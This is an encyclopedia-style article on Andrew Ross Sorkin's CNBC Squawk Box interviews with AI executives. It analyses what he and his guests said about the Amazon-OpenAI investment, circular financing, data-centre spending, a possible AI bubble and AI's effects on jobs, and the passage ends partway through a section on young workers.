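# Andrew Ross Sorkin's interviews with AI executives and investors on CNBC's Squawk Box

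## The programme, the interviewer and how the interviews work

Squawk Box is the weekday morning programme of CNBC, an American cable channel for business news. It airs live from 6 to 9 a.m. Eastern time from a studio in Times Square, New York, and ends half an hour before the stock market opens. CNBC makes it for investors, traders and executives preparing for the day. Its three anchors are Joe Kernen, Becky Quick and, since July 2011, Andrew Ross Sorkin. The podcast Squawk Pod carries many of the interviews.

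During the AI boom, the heads of the AI labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have become regular guests, as have the heads of the companies that supply and fund them. Sorkin asks them all much the same questions about whether the investment makes financial sense, what will happen to jobs, and who keeps the technology safe.

Sorkin came to television from newspapers. He started at The New York Times in 1995, aged 18, covered mergers there, and in 2001 founded DealBook, an email newsletter about deals that now has more than a million subscribers. His book *Too Big to Fail* (2009) is an account of the 2008 financial crisis, and *1929*, which took him eight years and came out in October 2025, is a history of the Wall Street crash. In *The Insane Productivity of Andrew Ross Sorkin* (2025), an episode of the podcast Acquired, he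 said that economists see cycles and systems, while he sees the people whose good and bad decisions produce the cycles. This focus on people's decisions shapes his questions. In CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026), the transcript of a joint interview on 27 February 2026, he asked his guests some version of "how do you think about that?" three times.

### Sorkin's own views on AI

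Sorkin has taken a public position on AI. In March 2026, the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him for an hour on the podcast episode *Are We Screwed If AI Works?* (Kantrowitz, 2026) about whether the danger lay in AI's success. In the written version, *Andrew Ross Sorkin on the Risk if AI Succeeds* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Sorkin said that people who ask him whether 1929 could happen again really mean 1932, when a quarter of American workers were unemployed. He thought AI that works was more likely than a market crash to push unemployment that high.

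Sorkin argues that the prices investors pay for AI companies make sense only if AI brings an extraordinary rise in productivity. Productivity, he says, means more growth at less cost, and in most businesses the cost is people. Kantrowitz objected that an AI able to do a fifth of the workforce's jobs should set off a boom in production, with new work to match. Sorkin did not dispute that there would be more to do, but asked who would have the money to pay for it.

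Much of their disagreement depends on that point. Sorkin said the economic pie has never grown exponentially, so some of one person's gain is another's loss. As an example, he said that when he needed a contract checked while promoting his book, he gave it to ChatGPT instead of a lawyer, who might have charged him up to a thousand dollars. ChatGPT found the problems he had seen and some he had not, marked up the text and drafted the covering letter. He expected most of the new wealth to go to the model makers, the big technology companies and people who are already successful, who would use AI agents for work they once hired staff to do.

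Sorkin used the 25% figure as an illustration. He gave no date or probability for it, and he thought a painful transition was more likely than permanent mass unemployment. Kantrowitz pointed out that software engineers, whose work AI did best, were not losing their jobs in large numbers. Sorkin agreed that this was true of the technology at the time, but not that it would be true of the technology two years later. If the technology stopped improving, he added, "then we really will have a bubble". On this view, improvements in AI protect investors' money but put more jobs at risk, which helps explain why he so often raises both subjects with the same guest.

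Sorkin had grown calmer about the money. He told Kantrowitz that the AI companies were earning more and that many of the huge sums they had announced would arrive in tranches, or instalments, rather than all at once. Two weeks earlier, he had questioned Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, about such an arrangement. He was still worried about uncertainty over depreciation and efficiency. Companies spread the cost of their chips over a set number of years in their accounts, but the chips might wear out or go out of date much sooner or later than planned. And if models shrink enough to run on phones and personal computers, the world may not need all the data centres now being built.

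He also worried about private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Neither the owner of a private company nor its lender wants to admit that the company has lost value, so the official valuations can stay high for a long time, which he called "mark-to-make-believe".

### How an interview comes about and travels

Guests appear when there is an occasion, such as a deal, a product release or a conference. Jassy and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared together on the morning Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI. Altman spoke to CNBC's Julia Boorstin on 9 July 2026, the day OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models generally available. The main conference is the World Economic Forum's January meeting in Davos, Switzerland, where CNBC sets up for several days and interviews one executive after another. CNBC (2026) listed Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief executive of Cisco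 and two White House technology officials among its guests for 21 January 2026 alone.

Sorkin told Acquired that he never shares questions in advance "as a policy and as a rule", though he often talks through themes with guests so that they are not unprepared. He considers the commercial break beforehand the most important moment of an interview, because he can use it to calm a nervous guest.

Sorkin's favourite way to raise a hostile point is to read out a critic's words and ask for a response. The accusation then comes from somebody else, and the guest has usually been worrying about it for weeks. He uses a looser version throughout the February transcript. When he raised circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products, he told Altman that "people oftentimes look at some of these transactions" that way.

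CNBC also labels interviews. It billed the Altman and Jassy conversation as "First on CNBC", claiming to have it before other outlets, and Sorkin closed by thanking them for coming to the programme first. The channel uses "CNBC exclusive" for a guest it presents as appearing only on CNBC. Both labels are the channel's own descriptions and don't indicate how hard the questions were.

After the broadcast, CNBC posts video clips of the interview, each with its own headline, and an unofficial transcript that anyone using it must credit to the channel. Interviews also appear on the podcast Squawk Pod. The Altman and Jassy interview was in that day's episode, after a discussion of job cuts at the payments company Block. Amodei's Davos interview aired on 21 January and was released as a podcast a day later. *How CNBC is viewing artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) reports that CNBC's president,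 K.C. Sullivan, told a conference in Lisbon that the channel would use AI to turn interviews with executives into summaries, stories and live transcripts.

Other outlets then quote a sentence or two, so people who follow these interviews only through headlines see the most quotable moment, which is seldom the most informative one. On 30 September 2026 the three anchors questioned Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, about AI and about reports that he might become the president's "AI czar". Clayton kept saying "superintelligence", President Trump's recently chosen name for AI. As the closing music began, Sorkin asked him, half joking, whether OpenAI needed to change its name. The media site Mediaite published a story before noon. *Andrew Ross Sorkin Trolls DNI Clayton for Parroting Trump's 'Superintelligence' Line* (Gilmour, 2026) focused on the joke and counted seven uses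 of the word. It gave far less space to what Clayton thought the government should do about AI.

### Three formats

The joint interview on the morning of a deal covers the most subjects. Sorkin and his guests discussed the terms of the investment, the cost of data centres, a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, layoffs and artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). But both guests were there to promote the same deal, and covering so many subjects left little time to follow up on inadequate answers.

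At Davos the three anchors often question one guest together, and there is even less time. The podcast of the Amodei interview, part of Squawk Pod's *Davos 2026* (2026), lasts 12 minutes and 40 seconds, or about four minutes per anchor, including answers, if shared equally. All three also interviewed Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, and Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs. Sorkin alone interviewed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and that conversation runs 15 minutes on Squawk Pod, enough for one interviewer to follow a line of thought.

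A long interview on location gives the interviewer time to return to a question. The clearest example on CNBC is by Sorkin's colleague David Faber, who met Altman on 1 June 2026 at the site of a huge OpenAI data centre in Saline, Michigan. CNBC (2026) cut the interview into four clips. Faber asked whether some $50 billion spent on the site would earn a return, let Altman talk about demand, and then came back to the sum. He also reminded Altman of OpenAI's claim that one of its models outperformed professionals in 44 occupations. Altman said he wished the company had written "small tasks in 44 occupations". This correction to his own company's advertising is more useful than a new forecast, and Faber got it because he had the old claim ready and enough time to raise it.

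### Which interviews are Sorkin's

CNBC's anchors and reporters interview the same small group of executives, so it is easy to credit Sorkin with a colleague's work. An interview counts as his here if he conducted it alone or with other anchors. In a panel, a question counts as his only if a recording or transcript shows that he asked it.

That leaves out some of the best-known conversations. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave Squawk Box a long interview in October 2025, but the credits of Squawk Pod's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 10/8/25* (2025) list Quick and not Sorkin. Quick also conducted the interview of 3 September 2026 about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though Sorkin had a small part in it. In CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), Quick returned to a question Sorkin had raised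 before the break, asking whether Nvidia had paid $12.9 billion to keep anyone else from owning the company. Huang said no, the company was worth that much.

Altman's summer interviews were with Faber, on the afternoon programme Power Lunch, and with Boorstin, whose interview CNBC (2026) ran on Squawk on the Street, which follows Squawk Box. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, spoke to Sorkin on 20 May 2026 and to Faber on 11 June. The Faber interview, CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj* (2026), was about Bezos's AI company Prometheus.

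The table lists Sorkin's main AI interviews of 2026. Dates marked "podcast" are when the Squawk Pod episode was released, which can be a day after the broadcast.

| Date | Guest | Who asked | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January (podcast) | Sarah Friar, OpenAI | All three anchors | Competition, business customers, advertising in ChatGPT |
| 21 January | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | All three anchors | The AI race, business customers |
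| 22 January (podcast) | Bill Gates | Sorkin | AI tools for African health clinics |
| 23 January (podcast) | Joel Kaplan, Meta | All three anchors | Spending on infrastructure, regulation |
| 24 January (podcast) | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Sorkin | Google's Gemini models, AGI, jobs |
| 27 February | Sam Altman, OpenAI, and Andy Jassy, Amazon | Sorkin | Amazon's investment in OpenAI |
| 20 May | Jeff Bezos | Sorkin | Whether AI is a bubble, the future of work |
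| 30 September | Jay Clayton, US director of national intelligence | All three anchors | "Superintelligence", the post of AI czar |

### The criticism of access

Interviewers who depend on powerful guests have a reason to go easy on them. Journalists call this the problem of access. The writer Anand Giridharadas raised it with Sorkin in December 2025. *Andrew Ross Sorkin on the AI bubble, our oligarchic era* (Giridharadas, 2025) lists among their topics the risks and rewards of access journalism, and why business journalism tells its stories from the chief executive's point of view. When a host of Acquired asked Sorkin what his critics say, he answered that some fellow journalists, whom he did not name, think he is too close to his sources.

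He replied that a reporter has to know people to tell a human, nuanced story about how they think, and that he can know them and stay objective. He said a good journalist is a "fairweather fan", who praises people when they do right and explains what was wrong when they do not. The host agreed and added that people Sorkin had written about critically still respected him. The setting was friendly, though. The hosts call him their buddy and had been guests on Squawk Box themselves.

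The defence is stronger for his newspaper work than for television. As a reporter he confirms a tip with two, three or four other sources before he prints it. In a live interview, investors hear an executive's claim as he makes it, before anyone has checked it. Sullivan calls being live "a differentiator" for CNBC. Guests cannot take back their answers.

Sorkin's other work adds to the pressure, because he also wants the people he interviews on Squawk Box to appear each December at the DealBook Summit, a conference funded by sponsors. Amodei was on the summit's programme in December 2025 and on Squawk Box the next month.

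The February transcript contains evidence for both sides. Sorkin asked Jassy how long Amazon would have exclusive rights to a product it was building with OpenAI, and how much revenue Amazon expected from OpenAI. Jassy described the product but gave neither figure. Sorkin later asked Altman about the exclusivity. Altman left the timing to Jassy, and the next question was about Anthropic. Sorkin was more persistent at the end of the interview. He asked whether OpenAI's new contracts, like an earlier one with Microsoft, contained terms that depended on reaching AGI. Altman talked about the pace of progress instead. Sorkin asked again, then cut in to press him a third time, and Altman said OpenAI was not signing new deals that would stop when AGI arrived.

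## Questions about valuations, spending and a bubble

Sorkin's joint interview with Altman and Jassy on 27 February 2026 is his most useful one about money, because Amazon also had to describe the deal in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Those filings contain several answers that the two men did not give on air.

### The terms of Amazon's investment

CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak* (2026) shows that Sorkin began with the deal's main terms. OpenAI was raising $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon. He did not say whether the valuation included the new money, but Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Finalizes $110 Billion Funding at $730 Billion Value* (2026) reports that it did not. With the new money, OpenAI was worth $840 billion, so Amazon's $50 billion would buy about 6% of the company. Nvidia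 and the Japanese investor SoftBank each put in $30 billion.

He first asked how the deal shifted the balance between Amazon and Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner until then. Altman said he was excited about both relationships. According to GeekWire's *Filings*, Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host OpenAI's "stateless" services, in which a program sends a prompt and gets a reply, and the connection then ends. Amazon got a "stateful" product, which lets an AI agent remember earlier work and act across several systems. Microsoft also takes a share of OpenAI's revenue, including from its deals with other cloud companies. According to Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* (2026), Amazon and OpenAI would have to be careful not to breach the Microsoft agreement.

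Amazon had announced that it would invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met", and Sorkin asked Jassy what that meant. Jassy said the second tranche would come when "certain milestones are met", without naming them. Sorkin then asked Altman whether the other investors had similar terms, and mentioned speculation that they all wanted OpenAI to list on the stock market. Altman said the company was open to going public at the right time, but did not say whether the other investors had similar terms.

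Sorkin was right to ask about a listing, because GeekWire found in the filings that an OpenAI listing is one of two events that would oblige Amazon to pay the $35 billion. The other is a milestone that the companies blacked out. Amazon could also choose to buy the shares earlier. Under Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), the commitment would lapse if Amazon had not invested the full amount by the end of 2028.

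While the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. GeekWire thought the undisclosed milestone was something other than AGI, because Altman's remark that OpenAI was not doing new deals that stop at AGI suggested as much. But Altman ruled out only deals that end when OpenAI reaches AGI, which doesn't exclude a payment that depends on reaching it.

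Amazon has since paid in full. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after the end of June, although OpenAI had not gone public. This does not prove that OpenAI reached the milestone, because Amazon could buy the shares at any time "in our sole discretion", according to a later filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). The total price appears to have been fixed in February, so Amazon had a reason to buy early if it thought OpenAI's value had risen.

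Sorkin also got no answer on air when he asked how long Amazon's exclusivity would last and how much OpenAI would pay Amazon. The payment is partly known. OpenAI already had a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and GeekWire reports that the new deal added $100 billion over eight years, an average of $12.5 billion a year. The length of the exclusivity is harder to find because the companies did not publish their collaboration agreement.

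Sorkin also asked how long the $110 billion would last. Altman called it "a very long runway", gave no date, and said he expected OpenAI to need more capital. He did not mention when the company might make a profit, and Sorkin moved on to jobs.

### Whether the money goes in a circle

Circular financing makes it hard for investors to judge how much real demand there is. Fortune (2025) explained the mechanism using an earlier plan for Amazon to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI would pay the money back to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for computing. Amazon would then report $10 billion of new cloud revenue, and OpenAI would get the computing without spending its own cash. Because Amazon records the investment as an asset and not as a cost, its reported sales and profit can rise even if nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. Fortune quoted a critic, Charles Fitzgerald, who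 said OpenAI would have to win the lottery to afford what it had promised to buy.

Altman partly accepted Sorkin's charge that the deals were circular. "This only makes sense if new revenue flows into the whole AI ecosystem," he said, and without that revenue the deals would be circular. He called suppliers and customers investing in each other "financial engineering", which the industry needs because it has to build data centres before they earn anything.

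That is a fair test, but Altman offered little evidence that the industry was passing it. He said revenue was growing extremely quickly, but the only number he gave was for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which he said had grown by "30 something percent" in a week. He did not say whether he meant users, usage or sales.

The deal's figures give a rough idea of how much outside revenue OpenAI needs. Even if OpenAI spent all of Amazon's $50 billion on AWS, that would cover only half of the $100 billion it had added to its AWS contract. The other half has to come from customers or other investors. OpenAI had also promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Of the $110 billion OpenAI was raising, $80 billion came from Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell to the AI industry.

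Jassy answered that he saw the investment and the chip sales as separate. He said OpenAI would not use Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, unless it was worth using, and he put its advantage in price and performance at 30 to 40%. That may well be true, but GeekWire found that Amazon would no longer have to invest the $35 billion if the collaboration agreement ended, so the contracts do connect the investment and the chip sales.

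At Davos a month earlier, Sorkin had interviewed a customer outside the circle, Mike Fries, who runs the telecoms company Liberty Global. Fries complained of a "massive gap between what AI can do and what I'm doing" (CNBC, 2026). He said his call centre was a little better, but he could not see the transformation. He also passed on a remark by the previous guest, Bret Taylor, who heads the AI company Sierra and chairs OpenAI's board, that the world would still get 80% of the benefits if companies stopped building giant AI data centres that day.

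Demand from such customers has grown since. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported that the 500 largest American companies were spending almost seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. This is the kind of revenue Altman meant, although Amazon did not give the amount. The AWS order book, which 鲍 (2026) put at $578 billion in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, is a weaker guide to this demand because OpenAI's two contracts, worth $138 billion when signed, could make up almost a quarter of the total.

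Amazon also profits on paper when its customers become more valuable, because it owns part of Anthropic, which trains its models on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $30.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, including a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on that stake. For the second quarter, *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) reports $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly related to Amazon's investments. Such gains depend on what investors will pay for AI companies, so they cannot show that those prices are justified.

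### Spending first and earning later

Earlier in February, Amazon had said it expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026. Sorkin asked whether Jassy had known then that a deal with OpenAI was possible. Jassy said he had, and that the company had included it in its projections. Sorkin then asked whether the cost would eventually tail off or keep rising "year after year after year".

Jassy answered that Amazon buys land, power, buildings and chips 18 to 24 months before it can earn money from them, but then earns money from them for many years. The faster the business grows, the larger its new spending is relative to the income from older, smaller investments, so cash flow looks bad even when each investment is sound.

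In an invented example, a company spends 100 in its first year, raises its spending by half in each of the next three years, and then holds it level. Each year's spending brings in 30% of that amount every year, starting two years later.

| Year | Spending | Income from earlier spending | Cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 150 | 0 | −150 |
| 3 | 225 | 30 | −195 |
| 4 | 338 | 75 | −263 |
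| 5 | 338 | 143 | −195 |
| 6 | 338 | 244 | −94 |
| 7 | 338 | 345 | +7 |

The first 100 spent pays for itself by the sixth year, but the company's cash flow worsens until the fourth year and stays negative until the seventh. If spending kept rising by half every year, income would never cover more than about 40% of it. For the company to generate cash on these assumptions, growth in spending has to fall below roughly 24% a year. Sorkin was asking about this levelling off, and neither guest said when it would happen. Altman expected total spending to keep rising, but as a smaller share of revenue.

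The example also works only if the assets last. Jassy said many of them have useful lives of 30 to 40 years, "like data center", but his list of purchases included chips and networking equipment, which go out of date much sooner. An asset that earns 30% of its cost each year for five years returns $150 for every $100 spent. If it lasts only three years, it returns $90, and the company loses money however strong demand is. Sorkin has worried about this elsewhere, but here he turned to Altman instead of asking Jassy how long the chips would last.

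Amazon's results since then look like the early rows of the table. Its free cash flow, the cash left after it has paid for property and equipment, fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, and then to an outflow of $42.4 billion in the twelve months to September. Meanwhile, AWS's quarterly sales grew 39% in a year to $46 billion, and its operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. The $200 billion plan has also grown. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy now expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, and that Amazon's shares fell 7% after the results.

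These figures fit Jassy's explanation, but they would look much the same if the newest spending never earned a return, because Amazon spends the cash first in either case. Operating income doesn't show which is true, because depreciation leaves most of the cost of new assets to later years. Jassy expects the money Amazon is spending in 2026 to start earning only in late 2027 or 2028. He has forecast that AWS sales will grow by more than 40% in each of those years, which would almost double them. Amazon also expects to increase its spending significantly again in 2027, so its cash flow may not recover soon even if he is right.

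### Anthropic's tenfold years

Dario Amodei had made a simpler case when the three anchors interviewed him at Davos in January. CNBC quotes him as saying that Anthropic's revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to almost $10 billion in 2025. He said the investments would be justified if the company could stay anywhere close to that curve.

Another tenfold year would mean almost $100 billion in 2026, but that could mean either annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, or calendar-year revenue, which is what the company earns from January to December. The two differ greatly when a company is growing this fast. If annualised revenue climbs steadily from $10 billion in January to $100 billion in December, the company earns only about $39 billion during the year. To earn $100 billion during the year at the same growth rate, it would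 have to finish with annualised revenue of about $256 billion. Amodei did not say which measure he was using, though a rise "from" one figure "to" another within a single year sounds more like annualised revenue.

His condition was also vague, since "anywhere close" to tenfold growth could mean fivefold or threefold. How much growth Anthropic needs depends on how much it has promised to spend. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examines the document the company filed before a planned sale of shares to the public, and describes a thriving business with $441 billion of commitments. Covering that sum would take 44 years of revenue at $10 billion a year, or almost four and a half years at $100 billion, before paying for anything else. The commitments make sense only if Anthropic keeps growing very fast, so a slowdown that would be harmless to most companies could be serious for Anthropic.

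### Bezos on why a bubble need not worry people

On 20 May 2026 Sorkin interviewed Jeff Bezos at the Florida factory of Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company (transcript in CNBC, 2026). Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, was about to list at a value of up to $2 trillion, and Sorkin asked whether that made sense. Bezos said he did not know enough about SpaceX's finances to say, but that space would be a gigantic industry. Investors who overpay for shares can still get poor returns, even if the industry grows that large.

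Part of the excitement about SpaceX came from the idea of putting data centres in orbit, where solar power is free. Sorkin asked whether that would undermine the investment in data centres on the ground. Bezos didn't think so, because orbital data centres would take longer than the two or three years Musk was talking about. He said that energy makes up less than 15% of the cost of a data centre on Earth, and that launch prices would first have to fall by 90%.

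Sorkin reminded Bezos of 1999, when people doubted that Amazon would survive, and asked where the economy was now. Bezos said that every experiment was getting money because investors could not yet tell good ideas from bad ones, but that the good ideas would earn enough to cover the losses on the rest. He said people should not worry even if it was a bubble, because when the biotech bubble burst in the 1990s, investors lost money but the world kept the life-saving drugs.

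Taylor had given a similar answer at Davos, though CNBC does not show which anchor asked the question. He said AI "probably is a bubble", with too many competitors at every level, and that he expected the market to weed them out over the next few years.

Bezos's biotech example supports only part of what he said. Suppose a company raises $100 million, develops a good drug, goes bankrupt and sells the patent for $10 million. Patients still get the drug, but the investors have lost $90 million, and another company's success doesn't repay them unless they own shares in it too. A bubble can therefore be good for society while ruining many of the people who financed it. AI may also leave less behind than biotech did. Research, software, buildings and power lines would survive a crash, but the chips would lose value every year they stood idle.

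Debt is a bigger problem for the comparison. When a company financed by shares fails, its shareholders bear most of the loss. If it has borrowed heavily, its lenders also lose money and may then lend less to healthy businesses, so a crash can hurt people who never invested in AI. Circular deals could add to the damage. Altman had treated them as harmless as long as revenue kept growing, but if growth stopped, companies that had invested in one another could all lose money at once.

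The American economy may have more to lose from a fall in AI stocks than it did from one in biotech. At Davos, Peter Orszag, chief executive of the investment bank Lazard, told Sorkin and his colleagues that the economy was "effectively two things, AI and high-income consumers", though he was optimistic about 2026. High earners tend to own shares, so a fall in AI stocks could cut their spending at the same time as companies stopped building data centres.

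## Questions about jobs

In his 20 May 2026 interview with Sorkin, Bezos said that AI would leave the economy short of workers. This became Sorkin's most widely reported exchange about jobs.

### Bezos's labour shortage

Bezos raised the subject of jobs himself while Sorkin was asking about data centres in space. Sorkin replied that students had just booed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, every time he mentioned AI in a graduation speech. Sorkin thought the students were afraid of not finding work. Bezos said they were afraid because smart people kept telling them that AI would replace radiologists and software engineers, and he said those people were wrong. He compared a software engineer to someone who is digging out their basement with a shovel and is about to be handed a bulldozer, and said that person should be "so happy".

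According to CNBC's transcript, Bezos expected AI to make the economy so productive that food, house-building and other basics would get cheaper, as long as governments did not regulate AI too early. Many couples who now need two incomes could then live on one, so some second earners would stop working and employers would run short of staff.

Sorkin asked whether there would be a transition cost. Bezos, still talking about housing, said AI should be able to decide on a building permit in ten seconds. Sorkin agreed and moved on to layoffs without getting an answer. The question was important because somebody who loses a job this year still has to pay rent, even if food is cheaper in ten years.

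Later Sorkin mentioned that Altman had talked about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Bezos said he would rather stop taxing people like a nurse in Queens who earns $75,000 a year and, by his figures, pays more than $12,000 in tax. That would save her about $1,000 a month while she has her job. If she lost it, she would owe little or no income tax, so the tax cut would be worth almost nothing to her just when a basic income would help most.

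### Whether AI caused the layoffs

Sorkin asked Bezos about layoffs at Amazon, Meta and Block, whose chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had cut 40% of the staff. Bezos said Amazon's were "not because of AI" and asked whether Meta's were. When Sorkin said that Dorsey had directly attributed Block's cuts to AI, Bezos told him to ask Dorsey.

Accounts differ on what Bezos said next. CNBC's transcript has "We've had a lot of people", which would be about Amazon. In *Jeff Bezos Lectures the Public, Saying They Should Be Grateful*, Landymore quotes him as saying with a laugh that Dorsey "must have had a lot of extra people". If Landymore is right, Bezos was suggesting that Block had hired too many people and that AI was an excuse.

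Amazon's own statements only partly support Bezos's denial. In June 2025 Jassy told staff in a memo that he expected AI to reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years, a forecast that Bezos's denial leaves out. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, Jassy told investors that AI was not really the reason, at least not yet, and blamed the layers of management that had built up as the company grew. By June 2026 the cuts had reached about 30,000, and The American Bazaar attributed them partly to efficiency gains from AI. *'AI is going to create a labor shortage'* (Gioino, 2026) also lists Amazon among the companies that have cited AI as a reason for cuts.

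Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI, even if AI does none of the work those employees did. A company that spends more cash on data centres than it earns, as Amazon does, has a reason to save on salaries. The Miami Herald reported that the big technology companies cut more than 95,000 workers in the first four months of 2026 while spending heavily on AI. Those figures do not show how many of the cuts paid for data centres, how many happened because AI replaced workers, or how many would have happened anyway.

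The layoffs do not disprove Bezos's forecast either. The Miami Herald's *Jeff Bezos makes strong argument about impact of AI on jobs* points out that one company can cut jobs while the economy is short of workers, provided that the people it lets go find work elsewhere. Bezos would still have to show that laid-off workers will find other jobs.

Sorkin also told Bezos that AI valuations depend on extraordinary productivity gains. Bezos expected such gains too, but the two men disagreed about what employers would do with them. If a company pays $20,000 a year for AI tools that let one engineer do the work of two, it can recover the money by employing fewer engineers, as Sorkin feared, or by selling more software, as Bezos expected. Bezos answered that an engineer's real job is to find problems and help solve them, and that people will never run out of problems.

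### How much demand would have to grow

People will not pay to solve all their problems, though those problems may well be endless. If ten engineers complete ten projects a year and AI doubles what each can do, the company needs 7.5 engineers when customers want 15 projects, ten when they want 20, and 15 when they want 30. Demand therefore has to grow as fast as productivity to keep everyone employed, and faster to cause a shortage of engineers.

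How much demand grows depends largely on prices. Economists call the strength of buyers' response to a price change the elasticity of demand. If the price of a project halves, demand doubles from 10 projects to 20 at an elasticity of 1. It rises to 15 at an elasticity of about 0.6 and to 30 at about 1.6. But the price may not halve. If engineers' pay is half the cost of a project and the other costs stay the same, doubling their productivity lowers the total cost by only a quarter. Demand would then need an elasticity of about 2.4 to double, even if the company passed on the whole saving.

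Bezos gave no figure for how much demand would grow. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes the same two opposing effects: AI can replace workers, or it can make them more productive and so raise demand for labour. It concludes that research cannot yet determine the net effect, because too little time has passed and companies still use AI only modestly.

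A survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026 provides evidence against Bezos's predictions of deflation and a labour shortage, at least in the near term. Genre and Parpais report the results for the Banque de France, the country's central bank. Over the next three years, the firms expected higher productivity, a moderately negative effect on employment and no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right, prices will give buyers little reason to buy more. But the firms may be wrong, since competitors could force them to cut prices, and Bezos may have had a longer period in mind.

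The idea that second earners will leave work depends on a very large fall in prices. A couple who each earn $50,000 and spend all of it can live as before on one salary only if their costs halve. If prices fall by 20%, they still need $80,000. A fixed mortgage payment would not fall, so their other costs would have to fall by more than half. Bezos's argument also depends on people wanting to buy a great deal more, so that the extra output can be sold, but households that give up an income because they have enough will not buy much more.

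The bulldozer comparison has a similar problem. Someone digging their own basement keeps the whole benefit of a faster tool, but a labourer paid by the hour to dig it earns less unless the bulldozer makes basements so cheap that many more people order them.

### His defence in June

Bezos repeated the forecast to David Faber on 11 June. In CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026), he called it "labor scarcity" and added that some people would stop working overtime. Faber asked whether everyone would share in the gains. Bezos said the gains "can't help but be shared", as those from the plough, penicillin and the iPhone had been.

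These examples show that useful inventions spread, but not that the people whose work an invention replaces will earn as much as before. Sorkin had told Kantrowitz that he worried about who would have the money to buy what AI produces. Bajaj, who runs Prometheus with Bezos, argued that inventing more things would create more jobs in engineering and manufacturing. The Deep Dive's *Bezos Warns AI Could Trigger A Labor Shortage* (2026) summarised the argument as companies having more projects than the economy has people to carry them out. The argument depends on demand in the same way as the example of the ten engineers.

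Six days later, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, Bezos said that people have "endless" things they want to do and that AI would remove the barriers. He was talking to Dave Limp, who runs Blue Origin for him, so he was unlikely to face a hard follow-up question. Gioino noted that Bezos did not address the layoff figures, which included more than 115,000 technology jobs lost by the end of May and a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was eliminating about 16,000 American jobs a month.

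### Jassy and Hassabis

Jassy had been more willing to say that some jobs would disappear. When Sorkin asked him about Block on 27 February, the morning after Dorsey announced the cuts, he said he had not really digested the news. But he expected many jobs that companies had "thrown human beings at" for 20 or 30 years to need fewer people. He also expected other jobs to appear, as they had after every earlier change in technology. He gave the example of the cloud solutions architect, who designs computer systems that run in data centres like Amazon's. The job did not exist 15 years ago, he said, and now tens of thousands of people do it, perhaps more than 100,000.

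That is a real new occupation, but a small one. At Goldman's estimated rate, AI would eliminate 100,000 jobs in a little over six months, so the economy would need many new occupations of that size, and much faster than in 15 years. Jassy also said there would be "some sort of transition" that everyone would work through together. Sorkin did not ask who would pay for it, and did not put the question about jobs to Altman, who was in the same interview.

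Sorkin also discussed jobs with Demis Hassabis at Davos in January, according to Squawk Pod. On a panel with Amodei that week, Hassabis said that AI could reduce entry-level jobs and internships that year and that he was already noticing this at Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind and Anthropic CEOs expect AI to hit entry-level jobs and internships* (2026). He thought new and perhaps more meaningful jobs could emerge in the near term. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that after AGI, "we would be in uncharted territory".

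Amodei went further on the panel and stood by his forecast that AI could eliminate half of all junior office jobs in five years, and perhaps in as little as one. By June, according to Gioino, Amodei and Altman had both softened their predictions as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. The planned share sales are a reason to treat the optimistic predictions with some care, though executives also had a motive for the frightening ones, which make their products sound powerful.

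Hassabis's forecast is the easiest of these to check, because he said which workers AI would affect and when.

### What has happened to young workers

The best American evidence is about people the age of the students who booed Schmidt. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. It divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do.

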